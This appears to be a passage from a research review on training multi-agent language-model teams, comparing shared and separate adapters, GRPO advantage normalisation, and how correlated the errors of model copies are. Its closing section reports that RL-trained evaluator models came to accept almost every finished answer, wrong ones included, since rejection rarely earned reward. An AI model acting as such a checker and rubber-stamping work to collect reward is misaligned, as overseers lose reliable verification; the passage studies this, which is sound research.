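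A decline can also have causes other than parallel copies. Eval-Opt with separate adapters declined at 1.7B, although neither of its roles has copies. Even a generator trained alone, without an aggregator, lost 7.4 points when its adapter took three optimiser steps at a time. Most runs with a shared adapter ended at or soon after their peak, so they may have been too short to show the same problem.

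There are several ways to handle roles that produce different amounts of data. Zeng and colleagues describe two of them. M-GRPO duplicates or drops records to give each sub-agent a fixed number, and WideSeek-R1 reweights records so that sub-agents do not dominate the gradient. Kimi K2.5 avoids the problem by freezing its sub-agents and training only the orchestrator.

### When the better choice changes

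Other comparisons favour separate weights for some tasks and shared weights for others. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced AT-GRPO, which changes which attempts GRPO compares. After the first turn, each attempt has a different conversation history, so an agent may succeed more often simply because its teammate gave it a better starting point. AT-GRPO therefore samples four outputs from the same prompt at every agent's turn, compares them and continues from the best. It also adds individual rewards, such as rewarding a tester for writing tests that a correct reference program passes.

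The table gives the percentage of problems solved in programming, where a coder worked with a tester, and in mathematics, where a reasoner worked with an agent that used tools.

| Benchmark | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, separate | 8B, shared | 8B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 20.9 | 24.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| APPS | 17.6 | 18.6 | 45.8 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests | 4.8 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
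| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 35.2 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.6 | 35.2 | 56.8 | 56.6 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that coders and testers benefit from separate policies because their jobs are very different, whereas both mathematics agents reason and can learn from each other's data. The OlympiadBench results at 1.7B fit this explanation, but the advantage of sharing disappeared at 8B. The AIME results are weak evidence because each year's competition has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes the score by 3.3 percentage points.

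The separate policies became highly specialised. In a grid path-planning task, a trained team of 1.7B models succeeded 96% of the time. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two agents' policies, success fell to 6%, the kind of loss that Bettini and colleagues had warned of.

The training method can also reverse the comparison. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act unequally often in a task. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a question succeed, and the search agent acts once in each of two successful attempts and four times in the failed one. Standard GRPO gives each of its actions an advantage of +0.38 in a successful attempt and −2.65 in the failed one. The average squared advantage is 4.7 over the search agent's six actions, compared with 1 over the eight attempts. The search agent's gradients can therefore be much larger than intended.

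Feng and colleagues instead calculate the mean and standard deviation over each agent's own actions. The search agent's advantages become +1.41 and −0.71, and their squares average 1. The table gives average accuracy before and after this change. With separate weights, each agent had its own complete model.

| Task and model | Shared, standard GRPO | Separate, standard GRPO | Shared, adjusted | Separate, adjusted |
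|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 56.8 | 57.5 | 59.0 | 61.1 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 57.8 | 58.1 | 62.3 | 60.7 |
| Search, 3B | 34.8 | 34.5 | 36.7 | 36.9 |
| Search, 7B | 41.5 | 28.0 | 42.5 | 43.8 |

In the search task at 7B, separate models trained with standard GRPO stopped calling the search agent and scored 13.5 points below the shared model. After the adjustment, they scored highest, so a comparison using only standard GRPO would have underrated separate weights. In mathematics, with the adjusted method, separate models did better at 4B and a shared model did better at 8B. AT-GRPO had shown the opposite trend with size, so model size alone does not determine which arrangement is better.

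Whether shared or separate adapters work better may also depend on how long training lasts. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained an 8B model both to search for evidence and to answer questions from it, with a different reward for each role. A shared adapter did slightly better early on, but separate adapters overtook it and their lead kept growing. Park and colleagues suggest that the roles first learn from each other's data and later need to specialise. In Zeng and colleagues' mathematics runs, the shared adapter was usually behind from early on, perhaps because roles with short outputs dominated its gradient.

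### Do copies of one model make the same mistakes?

Copies of a model can give different answers because each samples its own text, but they tend to fail on the same problems. At the peak of the 1.7B Voting run with separate adapters, voters solved 43% of mathematics problems on average. The table compares the measured results for three voters with the results expected if their errors were independent or identical.

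| | Independent errors | Measured | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one voter is right | 81% | 59% | 43% |
| All three voters are wrong | 19% | 41% | 57% |

An aggregator that only selects among the voters' answers could solve at most 59% of the problems. The team solved 51%, so better selection could add no more than about eight percentage points. Further improvement would require voters that succeed on different problems.

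The voting copies failed together because some problems were hard for all of them. Zeng and colleagues estimated how often three copies would disagree about a problem if each had the same, independent chance of solving it. Across all the mathematics runs, actual disagreement was 1.04 times this estimate. The copies' errors are therefore close to independent after accounting for the difficulty of each problem.

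This limits what voting can achieve. Suppose each copy has a 90% chance of solving each of half the problems and a 30% chance of solving each of the rest, and all wrong answers to a given problem are the same. One copy solves 60% on average. A majority of three is right on 97% of the easier problems and 22% of the harder ones, or 59% overall. With very many copies, the overall figure approaches 50%, because the majority is almost always wrong on the harder problems. Voting works better when wrong answers differ, since the right answer can then win with less than half the votes. Wrong answers often differ in mathematics, which may explain why voting among three responses raised the score of the model trained alone from 49.9% to 57.8%.

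The experiment cannot show whether voters with separate weights would make more varied errors, because the voters shared an adapter in both arrangements. Evidence from models built by different companies suggests that separate weights may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

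The formula for the variance of pooled gradients also applies to averaged forecasts. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only 15% when their errors have a correlation of 0.77, and by 53% when the correlation is 0.2. A high correlation does not prove that the models have the same defect, because even the best possible forecasts will all be wrong in the same direction if an unlikely event happens.

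*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids much of this problem by measuring how often two models give the same wrong answer. On two large sets of results, when both models were wrong, they agreed 2 to 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also made more similar errors. Choosing models from different companies may therefore make a team's errors more varied, but this benefit could shrink as the models improve.

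Similar weaknesses are a particular concern when one model checks another's work. In Eval-Opt on mathematics at 4B, the untrained evaluator could partly tell right answers from wrong ones, rejecting 67% of finished wrong answers and 21% of finished right ones. With a shared adapter, the evaluator rejected 58% of wrong answers and 57% of right ones at the last checkpoint examined. With separate adapters, it accepted almost every finished answer, including 10 of 11 wrong ones.

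Training had mainly taught the evaluators to recognise unfinished work. The generator almost never corrected a finished wrong answer on a later attempt, so rejecting one rarely earned a reward. Both evaluators also used the same frozen model as the generator, and no run used a different model for evaluation, so the results do not show whether an evaluator with entirely separate weights would have found more of the mistakes.
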